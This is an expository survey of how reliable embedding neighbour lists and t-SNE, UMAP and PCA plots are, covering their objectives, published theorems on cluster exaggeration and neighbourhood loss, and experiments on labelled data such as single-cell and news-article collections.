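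Repeating the analysis with different numbers of neighbours (k), such as 5, 10, 50 and 100, shows whether a conclusion depends on the cut-off. Printing each neighbour's distance from the query next to its name shows near-ties. If the distances of the 10th and 11th neighbours differ by only 0.001, which one makes a list of ten is close to chance. Wendlandt and colleagues found that the stability of GloVe lists was about the same for any k, while the stability of word2vec lists changed with k and with the frequency of the word.

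A second distance measure is a useful check on a neighbour list only if it can rank neighbours differently from the first. When all vectors have length 1, Euclidean distance ranks neighbours exactly as cosine similarity does, and Parupudi found that angular and correlation similarity rank pairs almost exactly as cosine does. Cosine similarity after subtracting the average vector is a better choice, as is the rank correlation between two vectors' coordinates. Large differences between the neighbour lists suggest that a shared direction or a few coordinates dominate the space.

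Neighbour lists for random query words provide a baseline that most published lists lack. Listing ten neighbours for each of 200 random words shows what distances are typical. With a vocabulary of 50,000, a word would appear in an average of 0.04 lists, so one that appears in several is probably a hub. The same sample helps interpret bias scores. If 70% of a job's neighbours lean male, that is remarkable when the average for random words is 50%, but not when it is 68%.

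## What mathematics says a flat plot can preserve

A projection plot replaces each vector with two numbers, which adds errors that neighbour lists don't have, and some of these are unavoidable. At most three points in a plane can all be the same distance apart, whereas d dimensions allow d + 1. In *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE*, Li and Mossel (2026) plot ten clusters of 100 points whose centres are all the same distance apart in ten dimensions. t-SNE separates the clusters but has to place some closer together than others, and those differences in distance don't reflect the original data.

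### How t-SNE places the points

Haridas and Murray (2026), in *On the Abundance of Critical Points of the t-SNE Energy*, set out the method in its usual form. Let x_i be the full vector of item i and y_i its position on the page. For each item, t-SNE turns the distances to all other items into shares that add up to 1:

p(j|i) = exp(−|x_i − x_j|² / 2σ_i²) / Σ_k exp(−|x_i − x_k|² / 2σ_i²), where k runs over all items except i.

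Suppose an item has only three neighbours, at distances 1, 2 and 3, and σ_i = 1. Their shares are 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01.

The width σ_i controls how fast the shares fall with distance. Users don't set it directly. They choose a perplexity κ, and the program adjusts each σ_i until

−Σ_j p(j|i) ln p(j|i) = ln κ.

Perplexity is roughly an item's effective number of neighbours. If five items had equal shares and the rest had none, it would be exactly 5. In the example it is 1.7. An item in a crowded region gets a smaller σ_i than an isolated one, so both have about the same effective number of neighbours. The program then combines the two directions into one affinity for each pair, p_ij = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n, where n is the number of items.

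On the page, t-SNE measures similarity with a different curve:

q_ij = (1 + |y_i − y_j|²)⁻¹ / Σ (1 + |y_k − y_l|²)⁻¹, with the sum over all pairs.

This curve has a heavy tail. The exponential exp(−d²/2) falls to about 1% at a distance of 3, but 1/(1 + d²) doesn't fall that low until a distance of 10. Items with a low affinity can therefore sit much further apart on the page than in the data. The tail is meant to relieve the crowding problem. As Verma's *Perils of Using t-SNE (and friends)* explains, clusters that have plenty of room in many dimensions press against each other in two.

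Finally, the program looks for positions that minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of similarities,

Σ p_ij log(p_ij / q_ij).

A pair adds a lot to this sum if p is high and q is low, which happens when the program draws close neighbours far apart. The opposite mistake, drawing two unrelated items side by side, adds much less. *On the continuum limit of t-SNE for data visualization* (2026) describes this as a deliberate trade-off that allows errors in large distances to keep local structure.

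No formula gives the best positions, so the program starts from a small scatter of points, often random, and moves them a little at a time. Two points attract if p_ij is greater than q_ij and repel if it is smaller. During the early steps, the program multiplies every p_ij by a factor α, commonly 12. This "early exaggeration" pulls neighbours into tight clumps that can still move past each other.

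The process can stop at a poor arrangement. In *Clustering with t-SNE, provably*, Linderman and Steinerberger (2017) ran a standard implementation on points along a straight line in three dimensions. The random start left the line tangled, and later steps could not untangle it. Haridas and Murray argue that for data spread evenly in all directions around a centre, the forces on every point balance in infinitely many different arrangements, some of which show clusters that the data don't have. Their proof relies on two unproved conjectures, and a real run may never reach most of these arrangements.

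### What UMAP minimises

UMAP starts from a graph that links each item to its k nearest neighbours, 15 by default. If j is one of i's neighbours, the link gets the weight

exp(−(d_ij − d_i) / σ_i),

where d_ij is the distance between the two and d_i the distance from i to its nearest neighbour. The nearest neighbour therefore always has weight 1. The program chooses σ_i so that the k weights add up to log₂ k, and every other item gets 0. If the weights in the two directions are u and v, the pair's combined weight is μ = u + v − uv. Similarity on the page is ν = 1 / (1 + a d^(2b)), where d is now the distance on the page and a and b are constants that set the shape of the curve.

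The published objective, apart from a constant factor, is to minimise

−Σ [μ log ν + (1 − μ) log(1 − ν)]

over all pairs. The first term pulls neighbours together and the second pushes other pairs apart. The ideal plot would have ν = μ for every pair.

Damrich and Hamprecht (2021), in *On UMAP's true loss function*, prove that the program in fact minimises something else. Calculating the repulsion between all pairs would take too long, so each time UMAP pulls two neighbours together, it pushes one of them away from a few randomly chosen points, five by default. On average, this changes the weight of the second term from 1 − μ to

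(D_i + D_j) m / 2n,

where D_i is the sum of item i's weights and m the number of random points. With 15 neighbours D_i is about 4, so for 100,000 items the new weight is about 0.0002, where the published formula would have nearly 1 for most pairs.

With so little repulsion, the best value of ν for a pair is μ / (μ + 0.0002). Even a weak link with μ = 0.1 gets a target of 0.998, while a pair without a link gets 0. Each target therefore preserves little of the original distance beyond whether the pair is linked. Damrich and Hamprecht confirmed this on data from worm cells. They inverted the weights so that the furthest of 30 neighbours counted most, and the plot looked much the same.

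They also gave UMAP 1,000 points from a flat ring, which needed no reduction, and started the program from the correct layout. UMAP still shrank the width of the ring almost to a line. Thin threads in a UMAP plot may therefore come from the method. The sizes of the clumps may also come from it. *Dimensionality Reduction Meets Network Science* (2026) shows a sparse and a dense cluster with equal numbers of points, which UMAP draws at a similar size. The distances in the neighbour graph still reflect the difference in density, and colouring the points by local density makes it visible in the plot.

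PCA makes the opposite trade-off. It has an exact solution and needs no random start. Because the plot is an orthogonal projection of the data, two points can never be further apart in it than they are in the full space. A wide gap in a PCA plot is therefore always real, though points that look close may be far apart. Neither t-SNE nor UMAP guarantees this. The drawback is that PCA merges clusters. With ten equidistant clusters of equal size, the variation between them spreads evenly over nine directions, and a flat plot can show only two of these, or 22% of that variation.

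### When real clusters are sure to appear

Linderman and Steinerberger proved one of the first guarantees for t-SNE. They treat a group of s items as a cluster if every pair in it has an affinity of at least 1/(10ns). During early exaggeration, the drawn cluster then shrinks exponentially until its diameter is at most a constant times

h (α Σ p_ij + 1/n),

where h is the size of the program's steps and the sum covers an item's affinities with other clusters. If those affinities are close to zero, the cluster contracts to a tiny dot.

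The guarantee works best with α around n/10 and h around 1. The usual settings, α = 12 and h = 200, also satisfy its conditions up to roughly 20,000 items. In larger collections the clusters still contract, but more slowly. The theorem does not rule out two clusters contracting onto the same spot, though Linderman and Steinerberger consider this extremely unlikely from a random start.

Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018), in *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization*, closed that gap. In their definition, a cluster is fully visible if the distance on the page between any two of its points is at most half the distance from either of them to any point outside. They prove that t-SNE with early exaggeration very probably makes every cluster visible if, for some number γ, each cluster has a typical squared distance b such that:

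- no two items in the cluster have a squared distance below b / (1 + γ), and each item has at least 51% of the cluster within b
- the squared distance between items in different clusters is at least (1 + γ ln n) times the larger of their two values of b

No cluster may be smaller than a tenth of the average size. With γ = 0.1 and 10,000 items, squared distances must be at least 0.91b within a cluster and at least 1.92b between clusters, so points in different clusters must be at least about 1.4√b apart. The minimum distance within clusters is the harder condition for real text to meet, because a single pair of nearly identical emails would violate it.

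t-SNE can separate clusters whose centres are close together relative to their radius. Arora and colleagues illustrate their result with ten round clouds of points (Gaussian distributions) in many dimensions, with centres only half a radius apart. t-SNE separates the clouds, while PCA and a random projection merge them. Two points from the same cloud are typically √2 ≈ 1.41 radii apart and two from different clouds 1.5 radii, so the silhouette score is (1.5 − 1.41) / 1.5, or about 0.06. They also prove that in d dimensions the centres need to be only about d^(1/4) apart, ignoring logarithmic factors, although the clouds have a radius of about d^(1/2). For 768 dimensions those figures are roughly 5 and 28.

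Li and Mossel point out that these proofs differ from ordinary use. Arora and colleagues let α grow in proportion to the number of items, and they analyse the plot at the end of early exaggeration, before the many ordinary steps that follow. Li and Mossel studied the final objective and found that, for random points on a high-dimensional sphere, the best possible arrangement puts nearly all of them in a tiny disc. Their theorem gives every point the same fixed σ, whereas the usual program tunes σ_i to the perplexity and stops at a local solution. Plotting software also rescales the axes, which would hide the shrinkage. In Li and Mossel's experiments, two halves of such a sphere mostly came out as separate clusters, but with the wrong neighbours inside each one.

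### Adding a constant to every squared distance

The theorems on cluster recovery assume clustered data and describe the plot that results. Someone reading a plot has to infer the structure of the data from it. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) show in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* that the strength of the clustering can't be recovered from a t-SNE plot.

The item with three others at distances 1, 2 and 3 has squared distances of 1, 4 and 9. Adding 99 to each gives 100, 103 and 108, so the distances become 10, 10.15 and 10.39. In the formula for p(j|i), this multiplies every exponential in the numerator and denominator by exp(−99 / 2σ_i²). The factor cancels, so the shares are still 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01. The perplexity is also the same, so σ_i doesn't change. t-SNE doesn't use the original distances after this step, so the set of possible plots is the same in both cases. Multiplying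 all distances by a constant makes no difference either, because each σ_i scales in proportion.

An item's silhouette score is (b − a) / max(a, b), where a is its average distance to the other items in its cluster and b is its average distance to the items in the nearest other cluster. If there are two clusters, with items 1 apart within a cluster and 3 apart between clusters, the score is (3 − 1) / 3 ≈ 0.67. Adding 99 to every squared distance changes the distances to 10 and about 10.39, which lowers the score to (10.39 − 10) / 10.39 ≈ 0.04 but leaves the t-SNE plot the same.

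Such data is easy to build by giving every item its own new coordinate, equal to √49.5 ≈ 7.04 for that item and 0 for all others. This adds 49.5 + 49.5 = 99 to the squared distance between each pair of items.

Bergam and colleagues prove that for any clustered data set and any fraction ε, there is another data set with the same t-SNE solutions at every perplexity but a silhouette score ε times as high. A plot with a perfect score of 1 can come from data with any score between 0 and 1. They also prove that any two plots t-SNE can produce for the same number of items, however different, can come from two data sets whose squared distances all agree to within 1%, or any smaller tolerance.

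This matters for text embeddings because squared Euclidean distance is twice the cosine distance when all vectors have length 1. In a space where the cosine distance is 0.10 between texts on the same topic and 0.30 between texts on different topics, adding 2 to the squared distances and rescaling the vectors to length 1 changes the cosine distances to 0.55 and 0.65 but again produces the same plot. A distance map would show the difference if its colour scale starts at zero, and so would a neighbour list that prints the distances beside the names.

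Unlike t-SNE, PCA also reports how much of the variance each component accounts for. If each of the two clusters in the example has 50 items, the first principal component accounts for 80% of the variance before the change and 5% afterwards. PCA still separates the clusters along that component, but the low percentage shows that the separation represents little of the variation.

UMAP does not have exactly the same property, since its weights use plain distances. Its plots should still barely change when a constant is added, because they depend mostly on which items are neighbours, and the constant doesn't affect that. Bergam and colleagues tried UMAP on a real data set and on an altered copy with nearly equal distances. The plots looked alike, though the clusters changed places. Reducing the data with PCA before running t-SNE, a common preparation, also means the property no longer holds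 exactly. Even with this step, Bergam and colleagues found data sets with similar plots and very different silhouette scores.

The exact construction may need as many as n − 1 dimensions for n texts. A model with 768 dimensions can't provide that many for 100,000 texts, so an exact copy with weaker clusters might not exist in the same embedding space.

### What survives the constant

Adding a constant to all squared distances leaves their order unchanged, so every item keeps the same neighbours in the same sequence. A silhouette score of 0.04 therefore doesn't necessarily mean there are no clusters. In the example, every item is still closer to all members of its own cluster than to any item outside it. Single-linkage clustering, which repeatedly joins the closest groups and depends only on the order of the distances, would find the same two clusters. Linderman and Steinerberger's definition,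 which uses affinities, applies equally to both versions.

Ignoring the constant can be an advantage. If unrelated random variation affects all 768 coordinates, it adds a similar amount to every squared distance, because hundreds of small contributions average out. If that amount is 99 on average, its standard deviation is only about 5, while the squared distances in the two-cluster example differ by 8. Most of an item's nearest neighbours would still come from its own cluster, and t-SNE could show this even though all the distances had become nearly equal. Bergam and colleagues mention this kind of noise filtering as a possible benefit and cite earlier work on it. When they plotted two Gaussian clouds in 250 to 4,000 dimensions, the distances grew more alike as the dimension increased, but the t-SNE plots hardly changed.

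de Bodt and colleagues give a similar reason why neighbour-based methods tend to work better than multidimensional scaling, which tries to reproduce all distances: no flat plot can reproduce hundreds of nearly equal ones.

The disagreement is therefore about whether the small differences in distance are meaningful. Magnifying them helps if they reflect a real difference in topic that is obscured by a lot of irrelevant variation. But t-SNE magnifies accidental differences just as readily. Bergam and colleagues started with 200 equidistant points, changed the squared distances by no more than 1%, and obtained very different plots. They designed those changes to have this effect, so random errors would rarely do the same.

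The order of neighbours can also be lost later in the process. *Differential rank preservation manifold learning* (2026) shows that t-SNE and UMAP enforce the order only through differences in affinity. In UMAP, the combined weights of close neighbours reach 1, so the differences vanish. In t-SNE, combining the affinities from the two directions can contradict the true order. If item l is isolated and i is the only item near it, i receives a very large share of l's affinity, and the pair can then have a higher combined affinity than i has with a closer item that has many other neighbours.

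### Why t-SNE pulls outliers in

t-SNE gives every item shares that add up to 1, including an item that is far from everything. Such an item therefore has a total affinity of at least 1/2n with the rest of the collection. On the page, its similarity to the others falls as it moves away. If the program drew it too far out, its affinities would exceed its similarities on the page, and the attraction would pull it back.

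Bergam and colleagues give an upper limit on how isolated a point can appear in a t-SNE plot. They measure isolation as the width of the widest empty strip separating one point from all the others, divided by the diameter of the others (or by 1 if that diameter is smaller than 1). In any t-SNE plot where the forces balance, this ratio is at most 3.266 plus a term that vanishes as the number of points grows, whatever the data. Even if an item were 1,000 diameters away from the rest in the embedding space, the gap in the plot would be at most about 3.3 diameters.

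A point that far out would still be easy to spot, so the theorem alone doesn't prove that t-SNE hides outliers. In the experiments, though, the ratio rarely exceeded 0.2, and t-SNE sometimes placed outliers among the other points. PCA roughly preserved the ratio. Someone looking for unusual items can avoid the problem by ranking each item by its distance to its nearest neighbour in the full space.

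### How many dimensions the neighbourhoods need

Perhaps a better method could succeed where t-SNE and UMAP fail. To find out, Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025), in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, consider every possible method at once. They represent the data as a graph in which a link means that two items are neighbours. A drawing preserves the graph at level α if there is some radius r such that

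- all neighbours are less than r apart
- all other pairs are at least αr apart

With α = 1, a reader could recover every neighbour by drawing a circle of radius r around each point. A lower α allows some non-neighbours to be closer than some neighbours.

Even a small graph can be impossible to draw in the plane at α = 1. Suppose an item has six neighbours, none of which are neighbours of each other. All six must be within r of the centre and at least r from one another. Any two of them must then be more than 60 degrees apart as seen from the centre, so at most five fit. At α = 0.5 more fit, but fewer than 25.

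Snoeck and colleagues prove that almost all graphs have trouble of this kind. For n items, all but a fraction 2^(−n/5) of graphs (about one in a million for 100 items) need a dimension of at least

(ln n − 2 ln 2) / (2 ln(8/α)).

A number of dimensions proportional to log n is also enough. This result covers drawings with any notion of distance. With ordinary straight-line distance and α = 1, however, nearly all graphs need at least n/15 − 1/4 dimensions, which is about 66 for 1,000 items.

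Suppose we toss a coin for each pair of 1,000 items to decide whether they are neighbours. Almost certainly, any two items that aren't neighbours have a neighbour in common, so all the points must be less than 2r apart and fit in a square with sides of 2r. If we divide the square into 16 cells with sides of r/2, points in the same cell are less than r apart, so at α = 1 they must be neighbours. At least one cell contains 63 or more points, all neighbours of each other. But with coin tosses, the largest group of mutual neighbours has only about 15 members, so a drawing at α = 1 is almost certainly impossible.

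"Almost all graphs" means graphs like this one, where every item is a neighbour of about half the collection. Real neighbour lists are much shorter, so Snoeck and colleagues also study random graphs in which every item has exactly k neighbours. The required dimension then grows a little more slowly, like log n / log log n. With k = 16 and α = 1, their formula gives 1.6 for 10,000 items and 2.5 for a million. The theorem uses a measure called doubling dimension, by which a plane counts as 3, so at these sizes the formula shows how the difficulty grows but doesn't rule out a flat plot. The six-neighbour argument rules it out, because in such a random graph an item's neighbours are hardly ever neighbours of each other.

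Clusters help less than one might hope. In the model that Snoeck and colleagues use, two items in the same cluster are neighbours with probability p, and two items in different clusters with a lower probability q. For k clusters of equal size, the dimension is very likely to be at least

[(1 − ξ) ln n + ξ ln(k/2)] / ln(8/α), where ξ = p − q + pq.

With p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, ξ is 0.89, so the requirement still grows with ln n, but with a weight of 0.11. If every item is a neighbour of every other item in its cluster (p = 1), ξ is 1 and the requirement depends only on the number of clusters. When α is above 1, there must be a clear gap between neighbours and all other pairs, and the requirement grows with log n even when p = 1.

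These clusters are less distinct than the probabilities make them seem. In a collection of 100,000 items with 50 equal clusters, an item would have about 1,800 neighbours in its own cluster and 9,800 outside it. By contrast, in an embedding space with clear topics, most of a text's 15 nearest neighbours should share its topic.

Real embedding spaces differ from random graphs in other ways too. Two neighbours of the same item tend to be close to each other, and the vectors vary in fewer independent directions than they have coordinates. Some graphs are easy to draw at any size, including chains, rings and separate groups of mutual neighbours. But embedding spaces also contain hubs, which are items close to dozens of others that are not close to each other, and these don't fit in a plane. Real collections probably lie between the random graphs and the easy ones, so a flat plot will preserve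 some neighbourhoods and break others.

As Snoeck and colleagues point out, none of this contradicts the theorems on cluster recovery, because a plot can separate the clusters and still scramble the neighbours inside them. Separating clusters takes far fewer dimensions than preserving neighbours. Verma shows that keeping k clusters at least a distance ρ apart, where ρ is a fraction of the plot's width, takes at least log k / log(1/ρ) dimensions. With ρ = 1%, a two-dimensional plot can keep at most 10,000 clusters apart.

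Snoeck and colleagues leave open how well a flat plot can represent data that lie near a low-dimensional curved surface, and what share of the neighbourhoods it can keep if it need not keep them all. A user can measure the share that an existing plot keeps by comparing each item's nearest neighbours on the page with its neighbour list from the full vectors.

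## Experiments on data whose clusters are known

Mathematical proofs can show that a plot may break up neighbourhoods or exaggerate clusters, but not how often this happens with real data. Experimenters therefore plot data whose structure they know, either because they simulated it or because every item has a label, such as a news article's topic. They then count the errors in the plot, and their conclusions depend heavily on which kinds of error they count.

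### Scores for a plot

The simplest score is the average share of an item's k nearest neighbours that are still among its k nearest in the plot. When PCA projects the four toy words onto a line, "man", "woman" and "queen" keep their nearest neighbour, but the nearest neighbour of "king" changes from "man" to "woman", so the score for k = 1 is 75%.

This score treats a near miss like a gross error. Trustworthiness takes the size of the error into account. If r(i, j) is j's place in the full-space neighbour list of i, and there are n items, it is

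1 − [2 / (nk(2n − 3k − 1))] Σ (r(i, j) − k),

where the sum covers every pair in which j is among the k nearest to i on the page but not in the full space. In the toy example the only false neighbour is "woman", which is second in the list for "king". The sum is 1, the factor in front is 1/8, and trustworthiness is 0.875. Continuity penalises lost neighbours instead, using the same formula with the page and the full space swapped. It is also 0.875 here, because "man" drops from first place to second.

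A perfect plot scores 1 on both, but a random layout of a large collection still scores about 0.5, so 0.8 is less impressive than it sounds. Van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich (2025), in *Why Can't I See My Clusters?*, also object that these scores can't explain why an expected cluster is missing. Their own two scores apply to the neighbour graph that t-SNE or UMAP builds before it places any points. An item's precision is the share of its link weight that goes to items with the same label. Its recall is

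s / (s + m),

where s is the number of same-label items it links to and m the number it misses. A strict version counts every same-label item without a direct link as missed. A lenient version counts only those that no chain of same-label links can reach. If the graph lacks the clusters, the layout can't be expected to recover them. If the graph has them and the plot doesn't, the layout is at fault.

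### Settings, starting positions and seeds

In 2016, Wattenberg and colleagues used small artificial data sets to show how much a t-SNE plot depends on its settings. Chatzimparmpas, Martins and Kerren (2020), in *t-viSNE*, list other pitfalls from that work, including meaningless cluster sizes and clusters that appear in random data. Van der Hoorn and colleagues rebuilt one of the examples, three well-separated clusters of 50 points in a plane, and scored the graph at different perplexities:

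| Perplexity | Precision | Lenient recall | Strict recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | very low | very low |
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | below 0.68 |
| 37 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| 68 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 80 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 149 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At a perplexity of 2, t-SNE broke each cluster into many fragments. At 149, the maximum for 150 points, precision was close to 0.33, the value it would have if every point were linked equally to all the others.

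A single perplexity value may not suit all of a real collection. Van der Hoorn and colleagues also used 19,029 nerve fibres from a brain, each described by 40 numbers and belonging to one of eight known bundles. t-SNE split bundles into several clumps at the common default perplexity of 30. A perplexity of 606 gave the best balance between precision and lenient recall, but one bundle needed 1,331 to hold together. At 4,609 that bundle was denser still, but several others had moved close to it and to each other.

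A low perplexity in t-SNE can create small clusters that aren't in the data, and a higher one can hide an overlap between clusters. In *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, Liu, Ma and Zhong (2025) drew 500 points from two overlapping clouds. t-SNE produced many small clumps at a perplexity of 5 and two tight clusters at 50, with the points from the overlap at the edges of the two clusters.

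The random seed can also change the plot. Van der Hoorn and colleagues ran UMAP twice on the nerve fibres with identical default settings. A small bundle was cut in two by another bundle in one plot but stayed whole in the other. Its fibres were well linked in the graph, so the layout had caused the split. Several runs with different seeds would reveal a chance split like this, but not an error that the method makes every time.

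Part of this variation comes from the starting positions. Coda, Arias-Castro and Mishne (2025) point out in *Cluster and then Embed* that after a random start, the placement of t-SNE's clusters relative to each other is meaningless. Kobak and Linderman proposed more informative starting positions in 2021, and de Bodt and colleagues write that modern programs benefit from them. Starting from a PCA plot may improve the overall arrangement, but Coda and colleagues still see a trade-off between separating clusters and preserving the distances between them.

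### Adding points to the data

A small change to the data can distort a t-SNE plot more than a poor setting can. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two Gaussian clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed two clear groups. When they added one point at the mean of the other 400, the two groups disappeared from the t-SNE plot but remained visible with PCA. The same happened with 1,000 and 5,000 points.

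The added point, at the overall mean, is an extreme hub. If every coordinate has a standard deviation of 1, two points from the same cluster are about √4,000 ≈ 63 apart, but each is only about √2,000 ≈ 45 from the cluster's centre. When the two clusters are close together relative to these distances, the overall mean is the nearest neighbour of nearly every point. t-SNE gives each point's neighbours shares that add up to 1, so the large share given to the added point leaves less for neighbours from the same cluster. Lowering the perplexity makes the added point's share larger.

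At a perplexity of 1, all of a point's affinity goes to its nearest neighbour. Bergam and colleagues use this case to prove that adding the mean of the data as an extra point can hide clusters from t-SNE completely. They compare a set of n equidistant points, which has a silhouette score of 0, with a set of two clusters that scores 0.42. In the clustered set, points are 1 apart within a cluster and √3 apart between clusters. The squared distance from each of these points to the mean is 1 − 1/(2n), which is slightly less than the squared distance of 1 between members of the same cluster. The mean is therefore every point's nearest neighbour in both sets, and adding it gives t-SNE exactly the same affinities for each.

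Adding a single point affected UMAP less in a test with 1,000 points, but adding several could still change the shapes of its clusters considerably.

The experiment also works on text. Bergam and colleagues used 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics, which the language model RoBERTa had turned into vectors of 1,024 numbers. Adding 220 artificial vectors, each a blend of ten random articles and one of two cluster centres, halved the silhouette score of the original articles in the t-SNE plot. Adding 1,100 distant outliers did not lower it. A distant outlier is in hardly any article's neighbour list, so it leaves the affinities between articles almost unchanged, while a blended vector links articles on different topics. UMAP tended to place outliers deep inside the clusters, which could make the clustering worse, while t-SNE usually left them at the edges.

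Bergam and colleagues designed the blended vectors to do harm. An ordinary collection is unlikely to contain so many, but it may well contain milder cases, such as news digests that cover every topic. Counting how many neighbour lists each item appears in would reveal them before anyone draws a plot.

Outliers that don't disturb the clusters can still be the items a user is looking for. In a sample of 5,050 financial transactions, 50 of them fraudulent, PCA kept most of the frauds apart from the other transactions, while t-SNE mixed them in.

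### Weak clusters on a distance map

Bergam and colleagues also applied their result about added constants to real data. They started with 2,638 blood cells, each described by 50 numbers, and built an impostor with practically the same t-SNE plot but much weaker clusters. They divided all squared distances by the largest, multiplied the results by a small number ε and added 1. With ε = 0.1, for example, all distances in the impostor would lie between 1 and about 1.05.

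The impostor set could be identified from its distance map, where the clusters were much less distinct. A tree diagram of the clusters had the same branches for both sets, but also showed how small the differences had become. A full map of 2,638 cells has almost seven million squares, so a user with a larger collection would have to map a sample.

### The dispute in single-cell biology

The most heated argument about these plots is over their use in single-cell biology. Biologists measure the activity of thousands of genes in each of many cells and plot the results. The tutorial *Current best practices in single‐cell RNA‐seq analysis* recommends UMAP for general exploration, but Chari and Pachter (2023) argue in *The specious art of single-cell genomics* that the plots are counterproductive even for exploration.

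They compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours in the full space with its 30 nearest in the plot. The average Jaccard distance (one minus the Jaccard similarity) was above 0.7 for both t-SNE and UMAP, so on average fewer than 14 of the 30 neighbours were preserved. Much of this loss came from PCA, a routine first step that reduced the data to 50 dimensions. For each cell type, they also ranked the other types by distance. The rankings in the plot had a correlation of at most 0.4 with those in the full space, and some were reversed.

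One of their examples compares two methods for merging data from different experiments. Both methods mixed the cells to a similar degree in the full space, but in the UMAP plots one appeared to mix them well and the other to leave them separate. Anyone who uses a plot to choose between two debiasing methods, or two ways of aligning images with text, could be misled in the same way.

In their best-known example, they trained a neural network, Picasso, to arrange the cells in the shape of an elephant while preserving distances as well as possible. They measured how well each plot preserved the distances between cell types and the spread within each type. The elephant plot preserved these about as well as the t-SNE and UMAP plots, and sometimes better.

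Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced these results but objected that both measures concern distances, which t-SNE and UMAP don't try to preserve. They added four others on the same three data sets:

| Measure | t-SNE and UMAP | PCA and elephant |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours on the page identify the cell type | over 90% | under 62% |
| 10 nearest neighbours kept | 15% to 40% | under 5% |
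| Silhouette score of cell types | more than 0.3 higher | |
| Match between clusters on the page and cell types | more than 0.25 higher | |

The last row uses adjusted mutual information, which is about 0 for a chance match and 1 for a perfect one.

A plot can lose most of a cell's true neighbours and still place the cell among others of its type. Suppose a type has 1,000 cells, and the plot replaces eight of a cell's ten true neighbours with other cells of that type. Only 20% of the true neighbours remain, but all ten neighbours in the plot are of the right type. The low shares in the second row support Chari and Pachter's finding about neighbours, but the first row shows that the plots are less arbitrary than one drawn in the shape of an elephant.

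The cell types came from clustering, which could favour methods that draw clusters. Chari and Pachter point out that common software passes the same neighbour graph to the clustering program and the plotting program, so agreement between the two is not independent confirmation. Lause and colleagues addressed this objection with a simulated data set whose classes they knew, and again only t-SNE and UMAP separated them. This was a single simulation, modelled on one of the three data sets, but it shows that labels derived from clustering don't explain the whole result.

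Two studies still disagree about how well a cell's label can be predicted from its neighbours in a two-dimensional embedding. Chari and Pachter used 50 neighbours, and their predictions were consistently worse in two dimensions than in higher dimensions. Lause and colleagues used ten neighbours and partly different data, and their predictions were about as good in two dimensions or better.

Lause and colleagues also found much higher silhouette scores in the plots than in the full space. They take this as a sign that distances in thousands of dimensions are too similar to be worth preserving. By Bergam and colleagues' standard, the extra separation is exaggeration. It helped to reveal the classes in the simulation, which were real, but would still have misled a reader who took the width of the gaps literally. Both groups advise against further calculations on the plot coordinates. Lause and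 colleagues recommend using the plots to form hypotheses and then checking them in the full space.

### From cells to text and images

The same trade-off appears with text. De Bodt and colleagues compared six methods on four data sets, including the 485,900 Wikipedia paragraphs. t-SNE kept more of each item's ten nearest neighbours than the other methods did, while PCA and multidimensional scaling best preserved the distances overall.

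PCA is probably less useful for text than for cells, though. After routine preprocessing, its first two components accounted for about 49% of the variance in each of the two cell collections, compared with 6.6% in the Wikipedia paragraphs. In one of the cell collections, PCA clearly showed three major classes, whereas t-SNE and UMAP split them into about a dozen families without showing which families belonged together.

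Labels need the same scrutiny here as in biology. The colours in the Wikipedia plots came from clustering the UMAP plot itself, so the match between colours and clumps isn't evidence that the clumps are real. De Bodt and colleagues use the colours only as annotation.

Items that belong between two groups are a particular problem. In plots of human genomes, a person with parents from different continents may appear inside one group instead of between the two. Liu and colleagues found the same problem with photographs. When they plotted image vectors from a neural network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, pictures that the network could not clearly assign to one class often appeared in well-separated clusters. An article about the economics of football could likewise appear inside one topic's cluster, and the plot would not show that it was also close to another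 topic.

### Diagnostics drawn on the plot

Some programs mark doubtful points on the plot. t-viSNE, an interactive tool, uses two numbers that t-SNE calculates for each item but normally discards. It colours each point by the width σ_i, which shows how crowded the item's surroundings are in the full space. It sizes each point by the remaining cost, Σ_j p_ij log(p_ij / q_ij), which is the item's contribution to the total that t-SNE minimises.

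Chatzimparmpas and colleagues demonstrate the colours on three simulated clusters of different density. t-SNE drew all three at about the same size, but the colours showed the differences in density and helped show that two adjoining groups were separate clusters. In the well-known iris measurements, the largest points lay where two species mix. A user can also select a group and compare the share of its neighbours that the plot preserves with the average for the whole plot, for several values of k.

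To help users choose settings, t-viSNE runs t-SNE 500 times and shows 25 plots, chosen to be as different as possible, with quality scores. It doesn't test whether similar clusters would appear in random data. A user can check this by shuffling each coordinate separately across all items, which destroys most of the structure, and plotting the result with the same settings.

Liu and colleagues calculate where a new item would land if all existing points stayed in place. They moved an item in small steps from the centre of one cluster to the centre of another. Between 47% and 48% of the way, its position in the plot jumped from one cluster to the other. Their perturbation score measures how far a point moves in the plot when its vector changes by a moderate amount. A high score means the item could almost as easily have landed somewhere else.

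Liu and colleagues' singularity score measures how strongly a point's position responds to a tiny change. It is 1 divided by the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. If that eigenvalue is close to zero, the loss is nearly flat in some direction, and a tiny change can move the point a long way. When high scores are scattered all over the plot, the perplexity is probably too low. They recommend raising it until the average of the highest 5% of scores stops falling steeply.

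They tested the perturbation score by adding photographs of textures to the CIFAR-10 pictures. t-SNE placed some of the textures inside the clusters for deer, trucks and cars. Given one texture and one ordinary picture from such a cluster, the texture had the higher score about 75% of the time, compared with 70% for the better of two standard outlier detectors. The score is therefore useful for deciding which points to inspect, but too weak for sorting them automatically. Computing the exact perturbation score takes 35 seconds per point on a laptop, or about half a second with shortcuts. Computing the singularity scores for all 5,000 pictures took 16 seconds.

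Both scores assume that adding or removing one item hardly affects the others. In Liu and colleagues' tests, removing an item changed the layout by only 3% to 7%. Bergam and colleagues' point at the mean clearly violates this assumption, so the scores may be unreliable in a collection with extreme hubs.

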